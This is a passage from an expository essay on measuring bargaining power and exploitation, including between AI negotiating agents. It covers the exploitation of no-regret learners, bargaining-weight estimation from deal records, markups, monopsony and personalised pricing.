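| Adds more bidding options, timed so that the program always buys | Close to $6,000, given enough rounds |

The $6,000 is the item's entire value to the buyer. The seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is, because the same scheme works for any mixture of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

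A program that never bids above its value loses less, as the second row shows, although the seller still earns more than with a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues also designed a buying algorithm against which no scheme earns the seller noticeably more than the best fixed price. The algorithm compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. In the example, this comparison would show that on $50 days it would have done better by bidding as it does on $25 days, when it stops buying after round 80.

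*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how far this extends beyond auctions. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could get by publicly committing to a strategy when the other side responds as well as it can. Under mild conditions, a player who plans ahead can get very close to this value against any no-regret learner, and can sometimes get more against a mean-based learner with three or more options. The player can't get more against a learner that meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. This standard requires that, for each option the learner chose, switching to a different option in all of those rounds would not have done significantly better.

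But even that stricter standard doesn't guarantee a fair share. In the invented sale, a seller that could commit to a price would choose one just under $100, and a buyer with no other offer would do best to accept, so the seller's Stackelberg value is nearly the whole $40. An algorithm that keeps the seller from getting more than this value protects the buyer from losing more because its learning is predictable, but the exploitation index against an even split could still be close to 50 points.

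The losses are much smaller in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a broad family of learners in these games. How much a learner loses depends on its step size, *η*, which sets how strongly it reacts to each new result. A learner with a small step size is slow to abandon bad options, so the opponent's gain grows with 1/*η*. A learner with a large step size overreacts, so an opponent that keeps switching strategies can gain in proportion to *ηT* over *T* rounds.

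Ignoring constants, a step size of 0.001 over 10,000 rounds gives figures of 1,000 and 10, and a step size of 0.1 gives 10 and 1,000. The learner does best at 0.01, where both are 100. In general, it can limit the opponent's extra gain to about the square root of the number of rounds, but no further. The loss per round therefore keeps shrinking without reaching zero, from one-hundredth of a unit over 10,000 rounds to one-thousandth over a million. In the repeated sales studied by Braverman and colleagues, by contrast, the buyer can keep losing the same amount per round however long the series lasts.

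These results assume an opponent that knows the game and the learner's exact rule. Real opponents would have less information, and a learner could also make itself less predictable by adding noise to its choices. However, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) shows that under several common kinds of noise, the opponent's gain still grows with the square root of the number of rounds when the learner uses a standard learning rate that falls over time.

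People can also take advantage of predictable learning by misleading their own agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose programs repeatedly decide how much to produce. Suppose each firm earns $100 when both report their true costs. If one firm tells its program that its costs are a quarter lower than they are, the program produces more, the rival's program learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to $112.50 while the rival's falls to about $56. But the rival can mislead its own program too. When each firm makes the most profitable false report given the other's, both understate their costs by a fifth, each earns only $72, and their customers pay lower prices.

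The two programs in that example may be equally capable. The advantage comes from a principal's understanding of how the programs respond to each other, so comparing the two models would miss it. The false report is not clearly unfair, because the firm lies only to its own software and the rival sees only real production. It resembles a bluff, and the rival can respond with one of its own.

Luring a buyer's program into overpaying is harder to defend. A seller that charges $140 for something worth $100 to the buyer, because it knows the program will keep paying, is using a defect in the program, even though introductory discounts are common and raising the price later involves no lie. A principal who saw the prices would stop buying at once. The principal could have chosen a safer algorithm, which matters for the vulnerability condition, but few people who use a bidding program know which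 learning rule it follows.

These theorems cover particular learning rules, and a language model that bargains in ordinary messages doesn't follow any of those rules exactly. It can still have stable habits, such as splitting the difference or relying on the first number it is given. Anyone can buy access to a popular model and practise against it thousands of times before a real sale, so a seller could find those habits without knowing how the model works.

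## Can bargaining power be estimated from records of deals?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the reservation prices and therefore knew what each side could gain. But a marketplace's records usually contain little besides prices. Economists have the same problem when they study hospitals, cable companies and car dealers. They use the prices to estimate each side's bargaining weight, which is the fraction of the surplus it gets.

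### One price, three unknowns

Let *v* be the item's value to the buyer and *d* the least the seller would accept, which is the larger of the seller's cost and its outside offer. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − *d* and the buyer gains *v* − *p*. The weighted Nash solution, which came up earlier as a possible standard of fairness, here only describes what happened. It is the price that maximises (*p* − *d*)^*b* × (*v* − *p*)^(1 − *b*), where *b* is the seller's bargaining weight. At that price the two gains are in the ratio *b* to 1 − *b*, which means that

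*p* = *d* + *b*(*v* − *d*), and so *b* = (*p* − *d*)/(*v* − *d*).

In the $92 sale, *b* is 32/40, or 0.8. The figure is only as good as the values that go into it:

| Figures behind the $92 price | *v* | *d* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | $100 | $60 | 0.80 |
| Analyst puts the buyer's value too high | $110 | $60 | 0.64 |
| Analyst puts the seller's cost too low | $100 | $50 | 0.84 |
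| Seller really has another offer at $80 | $100 | $80 | 0.60 |

An analyst who didn't know about the $80 offer would report 0.8 and credit the seller's agent with skill, even though part of the price came from having a second buyer. But if the seller could get the $80 only by walking out of the talks, the weight would still be 0.8.

People who need a bargaining weight but can't estimate one often assume it. Larsen and Zhang (2022) report in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* that American courts in patent cases assumed for many years that the two sides would have split the surplus, typically 50/50. More recently, courts have criticised that assumption as detached from reality.

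By comparing several deals, an analyst can estimate *b* without knowing *d* beforehand. Suppose the same seller's agent sells the same kind of item for $92 to a buyer who values it at $100 and for $108 to a buyer who values it at $120. The value rose by $20 and the price by $16, so *b* is 16/20, or 0.8. Putting that back into the formula gives a *d* of $60. If the analyst had put both values $10 too high, *b* would still be 0.8 and only *d* would be wrong. But if both values were 10% too high, *b* would drop to 0.73. The calculation also assumes that the agent bargained equally well both times and that the cost hadn't changed.

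### Many linked negotiations

A firm that buys from several suppliers will pay less for one supplier's product if it already has a good substitute. The usual model for this is Nash-in-Nash bargaining, short for a Nash equilibrium in Nash bargains. Each pair's price is its Nash bargaining solution, given that all other pairs reach agreement.

Suppose a buyer can use two similar items, each of which costs its seller $60. Either one alone is worth $100 to the buyer, and the two together are worth $170. Once the buyer has one, the other adds only $70, so each seller bargains over a surplus of $10 instead of $40. With equal bargaining weights, each item sells for $65. If the sellers merge and negotiate as one, the buyer could lose both items, so the surplus at stake is $170 − $120 = $50. The pair then sells for $145, or $72.50 each, even though the bargaining weights haven't changed. An analyst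 who overlooked the merger would divide the seller's gain of $12.50 per item by the $10 surplus and get a weight of 1.25, which is impossible because a weight can't exceed 1.

Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining*, give the same reason why hospital mergers can raise the prices insurers pay. The US Federal Communications Commission used a similar bargaining model to assess the merger of Comcast and NBC. Ho and Lee (2013), in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, estimate a bargaining model to weigh two opposite effects of having fewer insurers. Less competition may raise premiums and the payments hospitals receive, but it may also give the remaining insurers more leverage over hospitals.

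The Nash-in-Nash model assumes that every pair allowed to trade has something to gain, and that if one negotiation breaks down, the prices in all the others don't change. Critics have called it ad hoc. Earlier justifications assumed that each firm sends a separate representative to every negotiation and that these representatives can't talk to each other. Crawford and Yurukoglu, who used such a model for cable television, considered its treatment of information a weakness. Collard-Wexler and colleagues gave a better justification by proving that even when each firm coordinates its own negotiations, prices can end up very close to Nash-in-Nash prices if offers follow each other quickly. One sufficient condition is that firms on the same side of the market are substitutes for each other. The proof covers lump-sum payments, but not every kind of contract.

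The assumption that a firm's representatives negotiate separately and never talk to each other is less far-fetched for AI agents, since a firm can run a fresh copy of its agent for each negotiation without any shared memory. The assumption that other prices stay fixed when talks with one supplier fail seems harder to defend, because a purchasing agent could reopen a dozen other deals within minutes.

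The clearest numbers come from coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold a damaged artery open. Hospitals pay very different prices for the same stent. Grennan (2011) calculated in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* that, for one model in September 2005, a hospital at the 75th percentile of price paid $310 more per stent than one at the 25th, or about $300,000 more a year.

Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, used monthly prices and quantities from 96 American hospitals over three and a half years. The first step was to estimate what each stent was worth to each hospital from how doctors' choices changed when prices and available stents changed. The second step used the formula above, with the supplier's cost as *d*:

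price = cost + supplier's weight × added value

Added value is how much more surplus the stent creates than the hospital's next best choice. In the formula, cost is a constant and the weight is the rate at which the price rises with added value, so the two can be estimated separately, as in the example with two buyers. For one older type of stent, the estimates were a cost of $34, a weight of 0.33 and an added value of $2,980. They imply a price of about $1,017, close to the actual average of $1,006.

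Suppliers got between 31% and 36% of the added value on average. In the invented sale, a weight of 0.33 would give a price of about $73. Differences in bargaining explained 79% of the variation in what hospitals paid for the same stent, and differences in what the stents were worth to them explained the rest. On a scale where the best hospital scores 100, hospitals' bargaining ability ranged from 40 to 100, while suppliers' averaged 30. An average supplier would therefore get 30/70, or 43%, of the surplus from the weakest hospital and 30/130, or 23%, from the strongest. Those shares would give prices of about $77 and $69 in the invented sale.

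The suppliers' estimated average bargaining weight depends on the cost estimates, which were imprecise. It rose from 0.33 to 0.43 when costs were set to zero, and fell to 0.25 when they were set to the lowest prices in the data. Differences between hospitals remained important in both cases, so the study is better evidence about who bargains well than about exactly how much suppliers take.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

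Larsen and Zhang studied records of 131,443 used cars that banks, rental companies, manufacturers and other large sellers offered to dealers at six American auction houses. Each seller set a secret reserve price before the auction. If the highest bid fell short of it, the seller and the top bidder could negotiate by phone. About 30% of attempts to sell a car ended without a sale. This suggests that the two sides didn't know each other's limits, because if they had, they wouldn't have started talks that were bound to fail.

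When such negotiations went beyond the seller's first response and ended in a sale, the highest bid averaged $7,416, the reserve price $8,763 and the final price $7,869. These prices alone don't determine the seller's bargaining weight, because buyers may value a car at more than they bid and sellers may accept less than their reserve. If the bid was the most the buyer would have paid and the reserve was the least the seller would have taken, the seller's weight was 0.34, since the final price was about a third of the way from the bid to the reserve. If the buyer would have paid $8,500 and the seller would have taken $7,000, the weight was 0.58.

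Decisions to accept or reject offers limit what an item could be worth to the buyer. If the buyer's agent in the invented sale accepts $92, the item must be worth at least $92 to the buyer, assuming that the agent doesn't overpay. If the agent had earlier walked away from a final offer of $103 for the same item, the item is worth at most $103. A refusal followed by a counteroffer is less informative, because the agent may be hoping for a better price. If the seller's cost is known to be $60, the seller's weight is between 0.74 and 1. If the cost could be anything from $55 to $92, the weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

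Records of deals are better for measuring how often bargaining fails than for measuring how buyers and sellers split the gains. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) uses about 265,000 bargaining sequences from used-car auctions to estimate or bound what cars were worth to each side. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) makes similar estimates for eBay, in some cases assuming only that people accept and reject offers rationally. For the median product, 37% of negotiations failed even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. But as Larsen and Zhang point out, the bounds in both studies are too wide to show how much of the gains each side got.

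To get a single estimate, Larsen and Zhang used the reserve prices. A higher reserve makes a sale less likely, so a seller's choice of reserve shows how much keeping the car is worth to it. Suppose reserves of $85, $90 and $95 lead to a sale 80%, 70% and 50% of the time and bring in $68, $62.50 and $49.50 on average, counting failed attempts as zero. A seller that picks $90 over $85 gives up $5.50 on average to raise its chance of keeping the item by 10 percentage points, so the item must be worth at least $55 to it. Going up to $95 would raise that chance by another 20 points but bring in $13 less, so a seller that stays at $90 must value the item at $65 or less. With a continuous range of reserves, the two limits meet at one value. In the real data, a seller whose reserve was $300 below a car's estimated market value would have accepted about $2,000 below it.

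The buyers' values came from the auction, where each bidder has good reason to stay in until the price reaches what the car is worth to them.

The weight also needs a new definition when values are private, because neither side can take the whole surplus when it doesn't know the other's limit. Larsen and Zhang compare each side's actual gain with what it would get if it could make a single final offer and what it would get if the other side could. The weight is the actual gain's distance from the worse result, as a fraction of the gap between the two results.

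| Side | Actual gain per car | If the seller makes a final offer | If the buyer makes a final offer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $1,251 | $1,531 | $799 | 0.62 |
| Buyer | $957 | $647 | $1,135 | 0.64 |

These weights don't have to add up to 1. A total above 1 means that the two sides together do better than if chance decided who made the final offer. The weights also aren't surplus shares, so putting 0.62 into the exploitation index would be a mistake. Sellers got about 57% of the realised surplus even though their weight was slightly lower than the buyers'.

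The weights also depend heavily on competition. When car manufacturers were selling, the seller's weight was 0.91 and the buyer's was 0.045. For all other sellers, the seller's weight was 0.44 and the buyer's was 0.81. But when Larsen and Zhang included only those other sellers' auctions that had about as many bidders as the manufacturers' auctions, the seller's weight was 0.83. Having more bidders therefore seems to explain most of the manufacturers' advantage. An AI agent selling for a manufacturer would look very skilled in these records, even if its high weight came mostly from the number of bidders.

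### Estimating the skill of AI agents

An investigator can look up some of the information about an AI agent that economists have to infer about people. A log may record the most a buyer told its agent to pay, or the seller's minimum, along with any instructions about patience or tone. The investigator can then calculate *b* from the formula in a few seconds, without modeling the whole industry.

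A recorded limit may be lower than the item's value to the buyer, though, as with the budgets in Zhu and colleagues' simulations. If a buyer who values an item at $100 sets a limit of $90 and the price is $88, the seller's weight is 0.93 using the recorded limit but 0.70 using the buyer's real value. If the log has no limit, an investigator can give a copy of the agent a series of final offers and see where it stops accepting. This shows what the agent would pay, which may differ from what its principal would want it to pay.

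An investigator who has weights for many deals can estimate each agent's skill separately. Grennan's version assumes that the ratio of the two sides' weights equals the ratio of their abilities:

*b*/(1 − *b*) = skill of seller's agent / skill of buyer's agent

Here are three hypothetical deals between two sellers' agents, A and B, and two buyers' agents, X and Y:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Cost | Value | Price | *b* | *b*/(1 − *b*) |
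|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | $60 | $100 | $92 | 0.80 | 4 |
| B | X | $60 | $100 | $80 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | Y | $30 | $60 | $40 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Only the ratios between skills matter, so X's skill can be set to 1. Then A's is 4, B's is 1 and Y's is 2. A and Y have never traded, but the formula predicts a ratio of 4/2 = 2, which means a weight of 0.67 and a price of $86.67 in the invented sale. If they settle at $90, either chance played a part or A is unusually good against Y. The estimates depend on the agents sharing counterparties. If A had dealt only with X, and B only with Y, nobody could tell whether A was a strong seller or X a weak buyer.

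Project Deal's regression also had separate terms for the item, the seller's model and the buyer's model, but it used dollar prices. Using *b* puts cheap and expensive items on the same scale, but requires knowing both the buyer's and the seller's limits. The ratio also makes no sense as a comparison of skill when the price is past either limit. At $105, for example, *b* is 1.125 and the ratio is −9. An investigator should count such deals separately or work with surplus shares.

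Liang and Xu's negotiations between flagship models allow a rough check with real data. Five of their nine pairings, the ones with GPT-5.2 on at least one side, are enough to give each model a separate skill for selling and for buying. The formula then predicts the buyer's share in the other four:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Predicted buyer's share | Actual buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
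| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 79% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 64% | 61.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 60% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max | 82% | 91.4% |

That is a decent result for a simple formula, as long as buying and selling are treated as different skills. The two largest errors occur when a model faces a copy of itself. Four predictions are too few to establish a pattern, but such errors would be a problem for the equal-capability baseline, which relies on those pairings.

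Among hospitals and stent suppliers, a fixed level of skill for each firm explained only 29% of the variation in bargaining results. The specific pairing of firms explained another 36%, and the remaining 35% was change over time within the same pair. If AI agents are similar, a single skill ranking will miss much of the variation, and an investigator who wants to measure what one agent takes from another will have to test those two agents together.

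### Skill, patience, information and luck

A bargaining weight is whatever remains after the analyst has accounted for costs, values and competition. Grennan considers the objection that it could simply be "a measure of our ignorance", but gives reasons to think it is more than that. Some hospitals consistently did better than others across different suppliers. Hospitals also improved over time, and the weakest improved fastest, by about 11% a year compared with 4% for those near the top, which looks like learning.

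Even so, a consistent advantage may come from something other than skill. A hospital's high bargaining weight could mean that its administrators care more about price than its doctors do. *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* (Li, Murry and colleagues, 2025) found that used-car dealers get higher prices partly through bargaining power and partly by picking better cars and finding better-matched buyers. An analyst who didn't account for the quality of the cars would mistake its effect on price for bargaining power.

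An experiment with a single language model shows how much of a weight can have nothing to do with skill. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate, with the seller always moving first. They measured how far the price was from an even split, as a fraction of the surplus. Adding one half gives the seller's weight:

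| Instructions and information | Seller's weight | Price in the invented sale |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both know both limits | 0.63 | $85 |
| Both in a hurry, both know both limits | 0.78 | $91 |
| Both in a hurry, only the buyer's agent knows both limits | About 0.50 | About $80 |

The two agents were equally capable throughout, yet the seller's weight varied by 0.28. An investigator who saw only the 0.78 might conclude that the seller had a much better agent, when the causes were haste and the first move. Newer models than Gemini 1.0 Ultra may respond differently, but the problem of interpretation would be the same.

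Deng and colleagues used Rubinstein's formula to convert the first two results into discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28 per round. This calculation attributes everything except the effect of moving first to impatience. Someone who assumed equal patience could use the same prices to estimate a difference in skill. Researchers can't tell from prices alone which interpretation is right, but they can find out with an experiment that changes the instructions and keeps the same model.

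Replaying a deal is most useful for reducing the effect of luck on the estimate. Deng and colleagues ran ten conversations for each combination of value and cost in their main test, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. For example, if the weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, an investigator needs about 72 runs with each of two agents for a true difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors.

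Replays can also separate skill from patience and information, provided that the prompt sets both. An investigator can give both agents the same deadline and the same facts, then swap only the models. Varying which agent speaks first controls for the first-mover advantage. Keeping the item and counterparty the same also rules out better goods or easier customers as the explanation, but it means replays don't measure an agent's skill at finding those customers.

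Replaying a deal can't separate every influence on its outcome. A model may know from its training what used cars sell for, and nobody can delete that knowledge for a test. An investigator can remove a deadline from the prompt, but can't tell from the replay whether the principal needed the item that day. Deals with people are harder to replay, because someone who bargains over the same item again will remember the first time.

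### The talks that failed

As in the simulations, leaving out failed talks can make the wrong agent look stronger. Suppose two selling agents each meet 100 buyers for an item that costs the seller $60. Half of the buyers value it at $100 and half at $84, and neither agent can tell the two groups apart. The tough agent insists on $92 and sells only to the first group, while the soft agent charges $80 and sells to everyone. The tough agent looks stronger in records of completed deals because it makes $32 per sale against the soft agent's $20, but the soft agent makes more in total, $2,000 against $1,600.

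| Result | Tough agent | Soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 50 | 100 |
| Seller's average weight in completed deals | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Seller's average gain per negotiation | $16 | $20 |
| Buyer's average gain per negotiation | $4 | $12 |
| Seller's weight by Larsen and Zhang's definition | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Buyer's weight by Larsen and Zhang's definition | −0.17 | 0.17 |

The tough agent looks like the stronger bargainer if we count only completed deals, but it earns its own principal less than the soft agent does and leaves buyers with a third as much. Larsen and Zhang's definition ranks the two agents correctly because it includes failed negotiations. A buyer's best final offer is $60. The best final offer for a seller that can't tell the buyers apart is $84, which earns the seller $24 per negotiation and leaves buyers $8 on average. The buyers' negative weight means they would do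 better if the seller named that $84 price and refused to bargain.

Leaving out failed talks also distorts estimates of what buyers would pay. An analyst who saw only the tough agent's 50 sales would conclude that every buyer values the item at $100. Larsen and Zhang stress that without data on failed talks, a researcher can't even reject the assumption that both sides knew each other's limits.

Talks can also fail because of the mediator. At used-car auctions, an employee of the auction company relays offers between buyer and seller by phone. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, found that high-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers, mostly because they helped the sides agree faster. The software that passes messages between AI agents might make a similar difference. If an agent closes few deals on one platform, researchers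 should therefore test it on another before attributing its failures to tough bargaining.

An investigator can use replays even if the marketplace recorded only completed sales, because the replays produce their own record of failed negotiations. But the replays have to include buyers who left without a deal. If the investigator reruns only the tough agent's 50 completed sales, every buyer in the test will value the item at $100. The tough agent will close all 50 again at $92, and the soft agent will look like the weaker bargainer.

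## Can markups and prices in working markets reveal exploitation?

To calculate a bargaining weight, an investigator has to know what the item is worth to the buyer. Economists who study whole industries often lack that figure, so they compare the price with the seller's cost instead. The markup is the price divided by marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. At $92, the invented seller's markup is 92/60, or 1.53. The Lerner index, named after the economist Abba Lerner, expresses the same gap as a fraction of the price:

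Lerner index = (price − marginal cost)/price

The $92 sale scores 0.35 and a sale at $80 scores 0.25. Under perfect competition, sellers charge their marginal cost and score zero.

Neither measure shows how the two sides divide the surplus. If the item were worth $160 to the buyer, the markup at a price of $92 would still be 1.53, but the seller's share would fall from 80% to 32%.

### Estimating a markup without seeing costs

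Firms seldom reveal their marginal costs, so economists infer them. Ackerberg (2020), in *Discussion of "Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic"*, breaks the demand approach into three steps: estimate how customers respond to prices, assume or estimate how firms compete, and work out which marginal costs would make the actual prices the most profitable. The best-known version comes from a 1995 paper by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes.

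Suppose the invented seller charges many customers $92, and raising the price by 1% would lose it 2.875% of its sales. The increase would bring in another 92 cents on each item still sold. If $92 is already the most profitable price, the profit lost on the missing sales must cancel that gain, so 2.875% of the profit per item is 92 cents. The profit per item is therefore $32, the marginal cost is $60, and the markup is $92/$60, or about 1.53.

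That answer depends on how the seller competes. If it sets prices jointly with its rivals, customers can't avoid an increase by switching, and the group might lose only 2% of its sales. The same calculation then gives a profit of $46 per item, a cost of $46 and a markup of 2, from the same price.

The demand approach also needs detailed data on every product and a model of how consumers choose, so economists have to rebuild it for each industry. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an alternative that needs neither. Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski built on Robert Hall's work to show in 2012 how to estimate each firm's markup from its production data. They use an input the firm can adjust freely, such as materials. The input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it.

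markup = output elasticity of the input/input's share of revenue

Say a firm sells 1,000 items at $92 each and spends $36,000 on materials, or 39.1% of its revenue. If 1% more materials raises output by 0.6%, then an extra $360 of materials produces six more items, at $60 each. The formula gives 0.6/0.391 = 1.53, the same as dividing the $92 price by the $60 cost of an extra item.

Most datasets record a firm's revenue but not how many items it sold or at what price. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, showed that this can make the markup estimate worthless. To sell six more items, the firm in the example has to lower its price. The six items would bring in $552 at the old price, but the firm loses $192 by cutting the price of the other 1,000 items by about 19 cents each. Its revenue therefore rises by $360, or 0.391%. This equals the cost of the extra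 materials, because a profit-maximising firm buys materials until the extra revenue only just covers the extra cost. An analyst who uses 0.391 in the formula in place of the output elasticity gets 0.391/0.391, a markup of exactly 1, whatever the true markup is.

In an earlier version of their paper, Bond and colleagues doubted that such estimates reveal anything useful about differences or trends in markups without data on quantities. Adjusting revenue for the industry's average price doesn't help, because firms with market power are the ones whose prices differ from the average. But *Nonparametric Identification of Production Function, Total Factor Productivity, and Markup* (2020) shows that revenue data can be enough if the analyst models revenue explicitly as a function of output and the firm's observed characteristics. Fernald and colleagues reply that remedies for the missing prices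 tend to bring back the assumptions about demand or competition that the method was meant to avoid. They consider price data from individual firms the cleanest solution. A marketplace for AI agents would have those data, since it records every sale.

Markups depend on which costs are counted, and price data would not settle that choice. Fernald and colleagues report that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 1.19 to 1.45 between 1950 and 2016 if only direct production costs count, but from 1.15 to 1.17 if marketing, management and similar costs count too. In American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, markup estimates based on labour nearly doubled, while those based on materials fell by half. A similar question would arise about computing costs for a firm that sells through AI agents. If each sale uses $4 of computing, the markup at a price of $92 is 1.44 with that cost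 and 1.53 without it.

### What a high markup can mean

Even an accurate markup doesn't show that a seller exploits anyone. If the firm that sells 1,000 items at $92 also pays $32,000 a year for its premises and staff, it makes no profit at all. Fernald and colleagues give the general relationship:

profit as a fraction of revenue = 1 − (average cost/marginal cost)/markup

Here average cost is $92 and marginal cost is $60, so the profit is 1 − 1.53/1.53, or zero. A program that costs almost nothing to copy has a Lerner index close to 1 even if it sells for $2, and the markup may pay for writing it. Under the United Brands test, an excessive price is abusive only if it is also unfair, which leaves room for such cases.

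Exploitation can also occur at low markups. A seller that invents a rival bidder to get $92 for an item costing $85 has a markup of only 1.08.

### Wages below what workers produce

Economists have long used "exploitation" as a technical term in the study of wages. For Arthur Pigou in the 1920s and Joan Robinson in 1933, employers exploit workers when they pay less than the workers' marginal product, the revenue that one more worker adds. Robinson traced the gap to employers' power over wages, which economists call monopsony. If a pay cut drives away only some of the workers, the employer may profit from it.

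The gap between wages and marginal product depends on how readily workers leave. In an example from the research group CEPR, the elasticity is 9, meaning that a 1% pay cut leads 9% of the firm's workers to leave. The most profitable wage is then 90% of the marginal product. With an elasticity of about 1.9, it would be 65%.

That lower figure is close to the one Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) found for American manufacturing in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*. They used administrative data to estimate each plant's markdown, the ratio of marginal product to wage. The average was 1.53, so a worker earned about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generated. The invented sale happens to have the same ratio, equivalent to paying $60 to a worker who adds $92 to revenue. The sector's overall markdown fell between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has risen sharply since.

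The production approach can separate power over workers from power over customers. If a firm pays the market price for materials but holds down wages, it hires fewer workers than it otherwise would, and a markup estimated from labour comes out too high. Suppose the estimated markup is 1.50 using materials and 2.30 using labour. The ratio, 1.53, is the markdown. Other obstacles to hiring, such as the cost of training new staff, also raise the ratio, so an analyst could mistake them for exploitation.

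Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, measure the gap as a percentage of the wage and interpret it as the raise workers would get without monopsony. A markdown of 1.53 would mean a raise of 53%. This is probably too high for most firms, because as a firm raised pay to hire more workers, each additional worker would be less productive.

Pigou and Robinson's measure, the gap between a worker's product and wage, has a built-in benchmark, much like Wertheimer's competitive price. But the gap doesn't show whether a better negotiator would have narrowed it. Even an excellent AI agent negotiating a salary could face an employer that workers can't easily leave. To isolate the agent's effect, an investigator has to compare people who use different agents to deal with the same employer or buy from the same seller.

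### One item at two prices

Suppose a seller charges buyers with weak agents $92 and buyers with strong agents $86 for the same item, which costs the seller $60. The markups (price divided by cost) are 1.53 and 1.43. An investigator can compare them without knowing the cost, because dividing one markup by the other cancels it out and leaves 92/86, or about 1.07.

| Seller's cost | Markup on weak agents | Markup on strong agents | Ratio | Extra profit per sale to a weak agent |
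|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.07 | $6 (13%) |
| $60 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.07 | $6 (23%) |
| $80 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.07 | $6 (100%) |

The price difference is the same in every row, but it matters far more to a seller whose cost is $80. In the invented sale, the difference equals 15 percentage points of surplus.

The comparison fails if one group costs more to serve than the other. If weak agents send many more messages and return more items, adding $6 to the cost of each sale to them, the markup on them is 92/66, or 1.39. That is lower than the 1.43 markup on strong agents, even though weak agents pay more.

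Timing alone can explain why buyers with weak agents pay more on average than buyers with strong agents. Suppose a seller charges everybody $94 on busy days and $84 on quiet ones. If buyers with weak agents make 80% of their purchases on busy days and buyers with strong agents make 20%, they pay on average $92 and $86 respectively, even though both groups face the same price on any given day. Strong agents may know when to wait. If so, weak agents do cost their principals money, but the seller has not treated the two groups differently.

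Selection is harder to spot because it depends on sales that didn't happen. A seller might pick its prices at random, offering $86 to half of its customers and $98 to the rest. Weak agents accept both prices and pay $92 on average. Strong agents refuse $98 and buy elsewhere, so all of their recorded purchases from this seller are at $86. This $6 gap can appear even if the seller doesn't know which agents are weak. A log of all offers, including refused ones, would show that both groups were offered the same prices.

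### Prices for one shopper

The Instacart egg prices that Manchon recounts come from Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). To keep timing from affecting the comparison, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 groceries from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same time, without paying for them. In five tests in September 2025, 437 people submitted prices, and 193 of the submissions were usable.

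Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed by about 7%. At one Seattle store, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The researchers then tested whether the differences were related to age, race, gender, income or, where they had asked about it, experience with Instacart. Any differences between these groups were small and not statistically meaningful. With 193 shoppers across five tests, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but the result is consistent with Instacart's statement, reported by Fortune (2025), that it had shown the prices to customers at random and had not based them on personal information. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025.

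Groundwork Collaborative estimates that price differences of 7% could make a difference of about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If prices were assigned at random, most families would have paid something in between, so few would have lost close to $1,200. The tests could still have helped retailers learn which products people would pay more for, and the resulting price increases would affect all shoppers.

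In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called the extent of truly personalised pricing "not well understood". The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports, from limited research, that personalised prices probably raise profits, that they help some consumers and hurt others, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

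Personalised prices can help or hurt buyers, as a variation on the invented sale shows. The item costs the seller $60, ten buyers value it at $100, and ten others value it at $70. The most profitable single price is $100, which earns $400, and the second group buys nothing. A seller that can recognise the second group will also sell to them at $69, and each of them gains $1. But if the second group values the item at $85, the most profitable single price is $85, and the first group gains $15 each. Personalised prices would take away nearly all of that gain.

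The FTC says it has no authority to ban personalised pricing outright. It proposes treating a personalised price as probably unlawful if shoppers reasonably expect a common price and the seller doesn't clearly disclose the personalisation and the data behind it. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026), which also quotes Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, as saying, "We price the product, not the person."

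A seller's agent can personalise prices by haggling, without any prior data on the customer. Bergemann and colleagues interpret their negotiations this way, because buyers paid the best sellers different prices depending on how hard the buyers resisted. A buyer's agent that conceded quickly revealed what it would pay.

### What a shopping agent gives away

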